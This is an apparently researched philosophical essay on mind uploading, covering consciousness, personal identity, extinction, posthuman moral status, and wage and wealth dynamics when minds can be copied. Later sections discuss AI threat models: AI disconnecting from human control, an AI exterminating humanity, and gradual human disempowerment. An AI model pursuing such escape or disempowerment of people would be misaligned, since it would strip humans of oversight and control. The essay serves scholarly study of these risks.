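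Engineers could add the missing chemistry to the model. Seth accepts in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism, but a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. Chalmers (2014) observes in *Mind Uploading* that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. The disagreement is largely about whether consciousness is more like the rainstorm or the computer. Chalmers thinks it is more like the computer, and notes that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience any better than how silicon would.

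It is also unclear how much of Seth's case depends on life itself. Marilyn Stendera's *Beyond Disintegration* (2022) describes the views of some "enactive" philosophers, who think that minds belong to systems that continually produce and maintain themselves and would otherwise fall apart. On this view, that is why things can matter to a bacterium but not to a laptop. But Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If a machine could have them, a list of those properties would be a guide to building a conscious machine. Seth partly agrees, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. In his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he claims only that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". That counts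 heavily against an upload running on an ordinary computer, but less so against artificial neurons that regulate and repair themselves.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers without relying on any claim about life. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. This integration is measured by Φ (phi), which is calculated for the physical machine, not the program. In an ordinary computer, each component interacts with only a few others at a time, and the wiring is the same whether the machine is emulating a brain or doing accounts. Tononi and colleagues analyzed a simple computer that perfectly imitates a small network. They found that the network is well integrated, but the computer divides into separate parts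 with very little integration. The theory therefore implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would have no unified experience, even if its behavior were perfect.

The theory distinguishes between two operations that Chalmers treats alike. It implies that a patient could stay conscious if the neurons were replaced by chips wired together in the same pattern inside the skull, but not if the neurons' work were sent by radio to a data center.

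But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under integrated information theory, a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing almost nothing. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as big as a brain. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. The theory's conclusion that conventional digital computers would not be conscious is a reason for doubt about uploading, but not one to rely on heavily.

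No available test could show whether a transferred mind was conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting a measurement, and that a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines. Chalmers expects people to stop worrying once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally. They may well stop, but these friends would behave normally whether or not they were conscious. If people wrongly assumed they were, successors who felt nothing could gradually replace humans without anyone noticing.

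### What makes someone the same person?

Even if the upload is conscious and has exactly the experiences you would have had, it might be somebody else. Chalmers compares it to a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone kills you and spares the twin, you die. You survive uploading only if the upload is the same person as you, and being exactly like you doesn't guarantee that.

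Philosophers who hold a bodily view think that you are a human animal and last as long as that animal lives. Lienkaemper holds a similar view, telling the McGovern Institute that "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". The usual objection is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and that body woke up with your memories, most people would think you had gone with the brain. Some defenders of the bodily view therefore say that the brain is the part of the body that matters, as Bernal did.

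On psychological-continuity views, you are whoever carries on your memories, intentions and character. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid found a problem in the simplest version, which relies on memory alone. An old general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being a boy who was flogged, but the general has forgotten being the boy. If memory determined identity, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Modern versions avoid this by requiring only a chain of overlapping psychological links, but they differ over what must cause those links. Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes the narrow view, which requires the same brain to carry the mental life forward, from the wide view, which allows any cause, including a scan.

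People who believe in souls think that a person is an immaterial thing that could in principle leave the body. If a mind were moved into a computer, the soul might go with it, stay with the body or leave both. The upload's behavior would not show which had happened. The same is true of any other hidden feature that is supposed to make you who you are.

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favored a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a "further-fact" view, on which identity is something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. The rest were undecided or rejected the options.

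### Parfit's teletransporter

Most of this debate goes back to a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You step into a booth on Earth and press a button. A machine records the state of every cell in your body, destroys your body, and sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button. Parfit asks whether you have travelled to Mars or died on Earth.

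In the 2009 survey, 38% of philosophers said that teletransportation was survival and 31% said it was death. As expected, 67% of those with a psychological view of identity said survival, and 70% of those with a biological view said death. Uploading changes the material as well as the location, and in the 2020 edition of the survey about 54% said it would be death and about 28% said survival. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker (2011) argues that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than these older cases of bodily transfer. If he is right, philosophers are presumably more pessimistic about uploading because they doubt that computers can be conscious.

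Parfit then changes the story so that the scanner records your body without destroying it. You walk out of the booth and can talk to your replica on Mars, but the scanner has damaged your heart and you will die within days. The replica promises to look after your family and finish your book. Few people imagining this feel that they would survive on Mars, yet the replica is exactly as it would have been if the scanner had destroyed you straight away.

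Chalmers turns this into an argument against uploading. Dave has his brain scanned without harm, leaving BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload. BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends, seems to be Dave, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

One reply is the closest-continuer theory, on which Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely. That is BioDave if he still exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on whether a technician somewhere else had destroyed Dave's original brain. Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, adds that if there were several equally good uploads, someone would have to choose arbitrarily which one was really him. Another reply is that BioDave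 and DigiDave are both Dave. But then they would be the same person as each other, which can't be right when one is asleep and the other is reading the news.

### If identity is not what matters

Parfit's own reply starts from the fact that some people live with half a brain after surgery for epilepsy. He then asks us to imagine that each half could support a person's whole mental life.

If surgeons move one half of your brain into a new body and destroy the other, you survive. If they instead move each half into a different body and both patients wake up, you can't be both of them, since they are two people. There is also no reason to say you are one rather than the other, so you are neither. But each patient is related to you exactly as the single survivor was, and that was as good as surviving. The only difference is a second survivor, which can hardly make the outcome as bad as death.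 Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is "relation R", which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Two stages of a life are connected if there are direct psychological links between them, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links as hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The links can have any reliable cause. On this view, Dave has what matters in both BioDave and DigiDave, and would still have it in DigiDave if the scan destroyed him.

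Parfit accepted that the traveler with the damaged heart should regard dying as about as good as ordinary survival, because a replica of him is alive on Mars. People who can't believe this usually feel that there is a further fact about who will have the next experiences. Parfit thought this feeling was mistaken and that he was better off without it. No one has shown that such a fact exists, but existing explanations of the feeling don't reassure most people who imagine being teleported. Chalmers also notes that if Dave survives as both the biological original and the upload, DigiDave, it is unclear whether DigiDave has an equal claim to Dave's possessions.

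Michael Cerullo's branching view keeps the idea that identity matters but allows one person to become several, each a full continuation of the original. Keith Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, favor this view and compare a mind to a book, which is the same book however many copies exist. The logical problem about BioDave and DigiDave remains unless "same person" means something more like descent than strict identity, in which case much of the disagreement with Parfit is about words. The comparison with books also doesn't address the traveler's worry, because a conscious copy that dies loses all the experiences it would have had, whereas burning one of two copies of a book destroys only paper.

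### Whether going slowly helps

Many people who would refuse a scan-and-copy would accept gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Any one month's work seems unlikely to kill him. If it did, surgeons could replace that month's neurons one at a time, and replacing some single neuron would kill him. The ordinary loss of brain cells might then be killing people all the time. If Dave survives every step, he survives the whole operation. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave would survive, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

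Wiley and Koene think that preferring gradual replacement to scan-and-copy makes no sense. They imagine both procedures producing the same brain of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom. They connect the two through a third imaginary procedure, in which billions of artificial neurons, already in position, take over all at once.

This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. But even a chip next to a neuron takes over its work from 10 to 100 microns away, and across a whole brain those distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometers. It would be strange if survival depended on how far each neuron's work moved. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. Anyone who thinks speed matters must either name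 a rate above which the patient dies or accept that faster operations produce a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene reject both options and conclude that the slow and fast procedures must have the same outcome. They think both preserve the person.

Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Weber explains the difference by "immanent causation", meaning that an object's earlier states produce its later ones. New parts can join the object and help produce its later states only if enough established parts are there to absorb them.

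Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, three parts are new at any moment and 97% are established. If five change per unit, 85% are established. If ten change per unit, 70% are established, even though none of the original parts remain by the tenth unit. The established share is 1 − *rk*/*N*, where *r* is the number of parts replaced per unit of time, *k* is the time a part takes to become established and *N* is the number of parts. If every part changes at once, the share is zero. In Weber's view, a brain replaced gradually turns into a silicon brain, while in an instant replacement or a scan-and-copy one brain ends and another begins.

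This answers the charge that the preference is irrational, but it doesn't establish how slow the replacement must be for the patient to survive. If a chip becomes part of the brain after one second of work, then at any moment in a one-day operation only about one part in 86,000 of the brain is not yet integrated. If integration takes a month, the same operation is practically instantaneous. Weber gives no figure for brains and accepts that at some borderline speeds it may be indeterminate whether the patient survives. The argument also assumes that a person needs the same brain to continue, which anyone with a wide psychological view will deny.

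Wang thinks even the slow route fails. In Wang's view, a brain's way of working develops together with its particular cells, chemistry and history, and ends when they do, which Wang calls "mortal computation". If consciousness depends on mortal computation, an upload without it isn't conscious, and an upload with it has its own consciousness, not yours. Wang answers the point about everyday cell loss by saying that a living brain maintains and repairs itself, whereas surgeons impose changes from outside. But it isn't obvious why a part's origin should matter once the brain has absorbed it, as Hébert hopes will happen with grafts of young tissue.

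If the upload would be conscious, the main views give these answers:

| What survival requires | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan-and-copy | Copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living animal | You survive while the rest of your body lives | You die | You are the original |
| The same brain, even if its parts change | You survive if the change is slow enough | You die | You are the original |
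| Psychological continuity by any cause | You survive | You survive | Both continue you, so you are strictly neither |
| The closest continuer | You survive | You survive | You are the original |
| A branch of your identity | You survive | You survive | You are both |
| Your soul | You survive if your soul stays | You survive if your soul moves | You are whichever has your soul |

### Agar's wager

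The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* that people should refuse to upload, using reasoning modeled on Pascal's wager about belief in God. If Searle is right that computers can't think, a person who uploads dies and leaves an unconscious machine behind. If Searle is wrong, the person gains a better and longer life. But someone who refuses still has a good life, which medicine could probably extend greatly by the time uploading worked. Agar concludes that the added benefits of uploading don't justify risking death, so uploading is irrational as long as there is a real chance that Searle is right.

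In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy replies to Agar that almost everything people do carries some chance of death, so a rule against any action that might kill you would also rule out driving to a restaurant. Levy thinks Agar overestimates the chance that uploading is fatal and underestimates what people would gain if it worked. Agar has since defended the more pessimistic estimate. Levy's objection defeats the claim that any chance of death is enough reason to refuse uploading, so the choice has to depend on how large the chance and the gain are.

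Whether uploading increases your expected years of life depends on how long you would live without it. Suppose you have 20 biological years left and would live 1,000 years as an upload. If *p* is the chance that you survive uploading, then uploading gives you an expected 1,000*p* years, which is more than 20 if *p* is above 2%. If medicine could give you 500 biological years instead, *p* would have to be above 50%. For you to survive, the procedure has to work, the upload has to be conscious, and it has to be you. Someone who puts those chances at 80%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, gets a *p* of 16%. That gives them 160 expected years as an upload, so uploading is the better choice if the alternative is 20 years but not if it is 500.

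The sum treats every year as equally good. An upload would depend on whoever ran its computer, and a thousand years as somebody's unpaid and endlessly copied worker could be worse than dying. The sum also leaves out other people, who might lose a parent or friend without knowing it. Surgeons can estimate the risk of an operation from earlier patients, but we couldn't estimate *p* from earlier uploads, because an upload would report success whether or not the patient had survived. If Parfit is right, there may not even be a yes-or-no fact about survival to assign a probability to.

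The calculation also assumes that you must choose now. You could instead live your 20 years and upload at the end, when you would have very little biological life left to lose. Even a 1% chance of survival would then be worth taking by the same calculation. The main risk in waiting is that you might die suddenly or lose much of your memory before anyone could scan your brain.

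## When would our descendants be a new species, and would that count as human extinction?

What happens to humanity if everyone uploads their minds depends on what makes a being human, and biologists, transhumanists and philosophers use different tests for that. Whether one person survives uploading is a separate question.

### What biologists mean by a new species

The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. On this definition, a new species forms when a barrier to breeding appears. For instance, two groups might live apart for thousands of generations and change so much that they no longer mate, or their offspring are sterile, as mules are. Genes then stop passing between the groups, so the differences between them keep growing. Other biologists define a species as a lineage, a line of ancestors and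 descendants that evolves separately from other lines.

Both definitions work for people with edited genes. Someone with a dozen altered genes could still have children with almost anyone, so even a dramatic enhancement wouldn't create a new species if edited and unedited people kept having children together. A barrier to interbreeding might appear if engineers put the new genes on an extra pair of chromosomes. A mixed couple's children would inherit only one of the two extra chromosomes, which could make them less fertile, and after enough generations there might be two human species. Agar uses interbreeding as the test in *Humanity's End*, where radically enhanced people become posthuman only if they can no longer breed with the rest of us.

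David Roden objects in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) that a laboratory could transfer genes between two groups that can't interbreed naturally. If mixed couples routinely had children with a clinic's help, their infertility would do little to keep the groups genetically separate.

The breeding test gives no sensible answer for software. An upload reproduces by copying, if at all, and can't breed even with its own copy, so the test taken literally would make every upload a separate species. Biologists have similar trouble with bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and classify them largely by genetic similarity. But an upload has no working genes to compare. Classifying uploads by lineage works a little better, because an upload could alter its copies and they could alter theirs. But uploads might also trade skills and memories, and then their lines of descent would merge as well as branch.

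If surgeons replaced a person's brain with chips but left the rest of the body intact, that person could still have ordinary babies with ordinary brains. The test therefore gives the clear but odd result that this person is as much a member of *Homo sapiens* as anyone else.

### Greater capacities, or a life outside human society

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (healthy lifespan, thinking or emotional life) that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. A woman who stayed fit until she was 300 would be posthuman even if her mind was ordinary and her children were unenhanced. The definition applies to individuals and doesn't mention breeding. A person could become posthuman within a day, whereas a species is a population and usually takes many generations to form.

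Roden objects that the definition makes becoming posthuman sound like a gain, when some changes might bring losses as well as gains. The Borg in *Star Trek* have great collective powers, but each member has lost the ability to reflect and act alone. People might also link their brains so closely that they no longer needed language, and lose with it the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. They would be very different from us, but it is hard to say whether they would be enhanced.

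Roden himself defines posthumans by their independence. Humans live in a worldwide network of people, languages, cities, domestic animals and machines, which Roden calls the "Wide Human". Anything that depends on this network and contributes to it is part of it, so a cow, a phone and a toothbrush are "wide humans". The network's descendants include anything it produces by a technical process, and anything those products produce in turn. A descendant is posthuman if technical changes have let it leave the network and keep going without it, or if it descends from something that did. Roden calls this break a "disconnection", and thinks it could happen gradually or remain partial.

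The three tests give different answers for the same beings.

| Case | Breeding test | Bostrom's capacities | Roden's disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited lineage | A new species once it can't breed with other people | Posthuman if the edits bring, say, centuries of good health | Posthuman once its changes let it live outside the human network |
| Person with a replaced brain | Still *Homo sapiens* | Posthuman if the chips do far more than the neurons did | Human while dependent on human society |
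| Upload | No clear answer | Posthuman if it thinks far better or lasts far longer than a person | Human while people maintain its computer |
| AI trained on human writing | No clear answer | Posthuman if it counts as a being and its thinking greatly exceeds ours | Human while people build and power it |

The strangest case is in the last row, where Roden counts AI as our descendant because the human network made it. An AI trained only on simulated games would be as much a descendant as one trained on human writing. In 2013 Roden thought AI plainly hadn't disconnected, because people had to build it, maintain it and supply its power. Models that run in data centers still need people for all three. *Disconnection at the limit* (Roden, 2018) applies the same rule to robots, which remain part of the network as long as they depend on their human-related functions to exist.

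An AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and power stations would meet the definition. On the 2013 wording, so would a mindless machine that had escaped and could copy itself. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to break away, but doesn't rule it out. The definition is useful for identifying when humans have lost control of something they made, but less useful for identifying a successor to humanity.

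Roden also argues that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because we ought to understand what our technology may lead to. Nobody can know what posthumans would be like until a disconnection has happened, so nobody can judge beforehand whether it would be good. The obvious objection is that we should take precautions against something that could go very badly. Roden replies that a ban on every technology with uncertain long-term effects would rule out almost any decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm, and that evidence wouldn't exist until the technology was nearly ready.

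That is a fair criticism of the strictest precautionary rules, but it is a weak reason to go ahead. Wanting to learn how an experiment turns out doesn't by itself justify running it on everyone, particularly if people can't reverse it.

### What counts as extinction

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. On the strictest biological definition, humanity is extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct on this definition.

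A species can also disappear by turning into another one. If a whole population changes slowly, every child belongs to the same species as its parents, yet the latest generation may differ so much from the earliest that biologists classify it as a new species. They call the end of the old species "pseudoextinction", because its descendants are still alive. The date of that end depends partly on where biologists choose to divide the old species from the new one. Humanity could disappear this way, without any generation dying out, if people edited their children's genes a little in each generation.

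*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that killed everyone and then made paperclips forever would cause terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would be a successor. It would also cause normative extinction if a successor ought to do or feel something more worthwhile.

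Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that terminal extinction need not count as human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the paperclip maker. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. This excludes the paperclip maker if it lacks that status. Two people may therefore both want to prevent human extinction even though one hopes to keep *Homo sapiens* alive and the other is working to replace it.

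### A population that uploads

Suppose that uploading works and is voluntary. Most of the world's 8 billion people eventually upload and create digital children instead of having babies, so each biological generation is a tenth the size of the one before. The sixth new generation has 8,000 members and the eighth has 80. Torres gives estimates of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last, so somewhere around these generations the biological line could no longer sustain itself without technical help. By the tenth, after about three centuries, the expected number of babies is less than one, and the last biological human eventually dies of old age and is mourned by billions of uploads.

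This is terminal extinction as long as the uploads never grow new humans from stored DNA, but it isn't final extinction, because the uploads still exist. Under Bostrom's broad definition, humanity hasn't ended. Under Greaves and MacAskill's, it has survived if the uploads count as descendants and matter morally at least as much as we do. "Pseudoextinction" doesn't quite fit, since no member of *Homo sapiens* gave birth to an upload.

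Roden's account doesn't settle whether the uploads have become posthuman. They took over the human network from inside and never left it, but Roden describes biological humans as "obligatory" parts of that network at present, which leaves open whether it would be the same network without them.

The outcome also depends on whether the uploads are conscious. If Seth is right to doubt that ordinary computers can be conscious, the uploads may feel nothing. For anyone who thinks successors must be conscious, that would count as normative extinction, an outcome as bad as leaving no successors.

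Whether a species survives is a separate question from whether its members do. If everyone uploads their mind and each upload is a new person, billions of people have died, one at a time, while humanity in the broad sense has continued. But if people survive uploading, almost all members of the species are still alive even though the species has ended.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish involuntary extinction from a willed extinction that people could have prevented at every point but didn't. The uploading population fits the willed kind only roughly, because people made their own choices about uploading but nobody chose the combined result. The 80 people in the eighth generation could refuse to upload, but they would still have no realistic way to keep their species going by themselves.

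### Could posthumans matter more than we do?

A being's moral status determines how much its interests count and what others may do to it for somebody else's benefit. Most people think a mouse has some moral status and a person has much more. They also think all persons have the same status, however clever they are. The prospect of posthumans makes these views harder to hold together.

Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that being a person is a threshold for moral status. Anyone who can act on moral reasons and answer for their actions has crossed it, and being better at this doesn't earn a higher status, just as a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a mediocre one. On this view, posthumans with stronger versions of our abilities would be our equals. To rank above us, they would need a different kind of ability, and it is hard to say what that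 could be.

Jeff McMahan is less sure. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he notes that people usually explain their higher moral status by mental capacities that animals lack. If a large enough difference in capacities gives us a higher status than mice, a being whose mental capacities exceeded ours by as much might have a higher status than we do. Killing such a being might then be harder to justify than killing one of us. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why greater capacities would stop raising moral status at the human level.

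Agar thinks that if a moral status higher than ours is possible, we should expect to have trouble imagining it. A mouse can't grasp what makes persons special, and persons may likewise be unable to grasp what would make "post-persons" special. Moral status already rises from stones to creatures that feel, and again from those creatures to persons, so Agar infers that further steps are probably possible. Agar also thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary persons for their own ends, and we wouldn't wrong them by not creating them, since they would never exist.

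Two steps are weak evidence of a pattern. The argument also implies that we would find no evidence of a higher status, but that lack of evidence doesn't support it. Buchanan seems to have the stronger argument about posthumans who are only cleverer or longer-lived than us. McMahan's question remains open for stranger beings, though their strangeness could also give them a lower status. Roden describes possible posthumans with no sense of being a self, who might be unable to experience their lives as going well or badly. The usual reasons for respecting someone's choices might not apply to them.

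### Does the species itself matter?

Even if uploads were conscious, were the same people as before and had the same moral status, the biological human species would still have ended, and people disagree about whether that would be a loss. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes the process of "Going Extinct" from the later state of "Being Extinct". On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, because once everyone has gone there is nobody left to harm. Finneron-Burns has argued similarly that extinction would not be wrong if it had no unwanted effects on anyone alive.

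Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view, which is in tension with the charge that transhumanists are replacing humanity while claiming to enhance it. If every replacement were voluntary and painless and cut no life short, an equivalence view would give Torres no reason to object. To object, Torres would have to predict that real replacements would not meet those conditions, or rely on the other views with which Torres has some sympathy.

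On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, but most of the losses people mention wouldn't occur if humanity uploaded itself. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because of the happiness it would prevent, and uploads could be happy. Hans Jonas valued humans as the only known beings who can take responsibility for their actions, and uploads could do that too. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler comes closer to valuing the species itself. He thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and his examples include singing, dancing, friendship and family celebrations. Uploads could remain friends and tell jokes, but pregnancy, growing up in a body and perhaps dancing would survive only as simulations or memories.

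People who want to protect the species for its own sake, including supporters of a proposed treaty against species-altering technology, need a reason that would still apply if uploads kept all of this. One candidate is the loyalty to fellow humans that Bernard Williams defended. This loyalty doesn't require *Homo sapiens* to have a precise beginning or end. Languages don't have one either, yet the last speakers of a language can reasonably mourn it even if their grandchildren can say everything they need to in another.

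## What would happen to people who stayed biological?

In the story about voluntary uploading, the last biological humans die of old age and billions of uploads mourn them. The story leaves out how those humans would support themselves in an economy shared with minds that a computer could copy in minutes. Once digital minds could do their jobs, biological humans would need some other way to pay for food, land and energy, and some reason to think they could keep their property.

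### What copying does to wages

The best-known model comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which assumes that uploading works before anyone can build human-level AI. Employers still need human minds, but for the first time they can manufacture more of them.

His example is an upload who practices contract law. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. If lawyers' wages are high, it can borrow the money for its own computer and body and repay the loan from its earnings. She can accept such offers repeatedly, but each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages.

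Suppose, using invented figures, that a human contract lawyer earns $100,000 a year. An uploaded copy of the lawyer spends $6,000 a year on computing power and loan payments, and thinks life is worth living if it has another $2,000. Copying then stays worthwhile until the wage falls to about $8,000. Even if most uploads refuse to live on that, a few willing ones are enough to bring the wage down that far, as long as they can't agree to hold it up. A biological lawyer who needs $20,000 for food and rent has to find another income.

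Hanson expects the process to change what uploads want as well. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and those people's copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. An upload like this might see its own deletion as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since it would lose only its memories since the last copy. Lineages that invested well would outgrow those that copied themselves recklessly, so Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though he does expect them to give up any pleasure that didn't earn back its cost.

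In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length version of the model, Hanson predicted an economy that doubles every month or so. ("Em" is short for emulation.) Companies today can build machines quickly, but a new worker takes two decades to grow up. If factories could make workers too, that delay would no longer slow growth.

Wages for biological people would fall along with everyone else's, though Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early uploads would have low-quality bodies. Total wealth would rise, so anyone who owned part of it could stop working and still get richer. Hanson tells readers who don't want to become uploads that are copied many times to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

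A review of the book in Econlib (2016) accepts the technology for the sake of argument but finds the reasoning less than rigorous. The step about wages seems solid, since it requires only cheap copying and a few willing workers. The prediction that everyone else would do well is less certain, because it assumes that people own a range of investments. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value. Hanson suggested that people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before uploads arrive. Failing that, governments could tax uploads and their copies to compensate those who lose out. He admitted that governments often fail to make such deals, and that this tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich if wealth is measured per copy.

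The first workers that anyone can copy will now probably be AIs rather than uploads. In a talk on the book, Hanson reported that veteran AI researchers estimated that 20 years of progress had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. AI has moved much faster than that. AIs would drive wages down as uploads would, and perhaps further, because an AI can work without finding its life worth living. An upload keeps its wages after repaying its loan, but an AI's earnings go to its owner. Humans as a group might therefore start out owning nearly everything, with very few people owning most of it.

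### What competition might select away

Bostrom took the point about values further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, uploads start outsourcing mental tasks. An upload buys a specialized program to do its arithmetic, then another to put its thoughts into words, and each purchase makes it more competitive. Eventually the economy consists of efficient modules trading with one another, and nothing in it is conscious.

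In another scenario the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humor, music and play may have evolved partly because they let people show off qualities that others couldn't check directly. Digital minds might be able to inspect one another's abilities, in which case they would no longer need to spend time making music to demonstrate them.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in a post available at Slate Star Codex Abridged, thinks something like this is bound to happen. He argues that if minds compete at subsistence level and can edit themselves and each other, they will lose whatever doesn't maximize output, including love, family, art and hobbies. He has debated this with Hanson, who thinks such a future is not necessarily so bad.

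This outcome is not inevitable. A mind that lives on rent from land isn't competing at subsistence level, and it can keep its hobbies as long as it keeps the land. Minds that enjoy life and multiply slowly could also increase in number even as their share of the population shrank. The fate of consciousness is harder to predict, because nobody knows what it contributes to a mind's work. If it comes automatically with certain useful abilities, as many functionalists would expect, competition might preserve it. If Seth is right to doubt that computers can be conscious, digital workers may never have had consciousness to lose.

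Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind prosper. Without one, people who stayed biological could end up living beside minds that had lost any fondness for them because that fondness cost money.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People can also lose their influence while everybody involved means well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so its effects are easy to overlook.

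Labor has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Consumers get their money mainly from work. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, which they want because they are consumers too. If AI does the work, people stop earning and spending this money, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

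This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, as in Ball's example of owners who stop directing their own firms. An employer who hires a person must also pay at least the minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, and few of these obligations apply to AI. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and makes automation more necessary.

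Voters could try to protect themselves, but companies that profit from automation would spend part of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, and they would have more to spend each year. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. It might also use AI to influence what they believe, making it harder for them to organize.

Oil revenue is a rough test of how governments behave when they don't depend on their citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously but give them little say. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and has kept its elections and put much of the money in a public fund. This suggests that institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from, at least if they are already strong. But every oil state still has human officials, soldiers and police who can refuse orders, while the state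 Kulveit and colleagues describe could replace them too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters because a gradual loss gives people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show that every country would follow those incentives to the end, particularly while voters could still change the rules.

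### Comfort and security

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is wealthy by every usual measure. A simple calculation shows how the first could lead to the second.

Suppose that humans own 10% of the world's capital and digital minds own 90%. Capital earns 10% a year after inflation. Digital minds reinvest all of it, while humans spend a third of their returns and reinvest the rest, so human wealth grows by about 6.7% a year. After *t* years, the human share is

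0.1 × 1.067^*t* / (0.1 × 1.067^*t* + 0.9 × 1.1^*t*).

The last column of the table adds the assumption that the price of land rises as fast as the world's total wealth.

| Year | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all capital | Land that human wealth could buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 25 | 5 times | 4.9% | 49% |
| 50 | 25 times | 2.3% | 23% |
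| 100 | 635 times | 0.5% | 5% |

After 50 years these people own about 25 times as much as they did and can spend 25 times as much on anything factories can make more of. But the supply of land is fixed, so how much of it people can buy depends on their share of total wealth. Families who own their homes could stay in them, but renters would be bidding against digital minds whose wealth had grown 117-fold. If energy and farmland became scarce in the same way, some people could go hungry while average human wealth was still rising.

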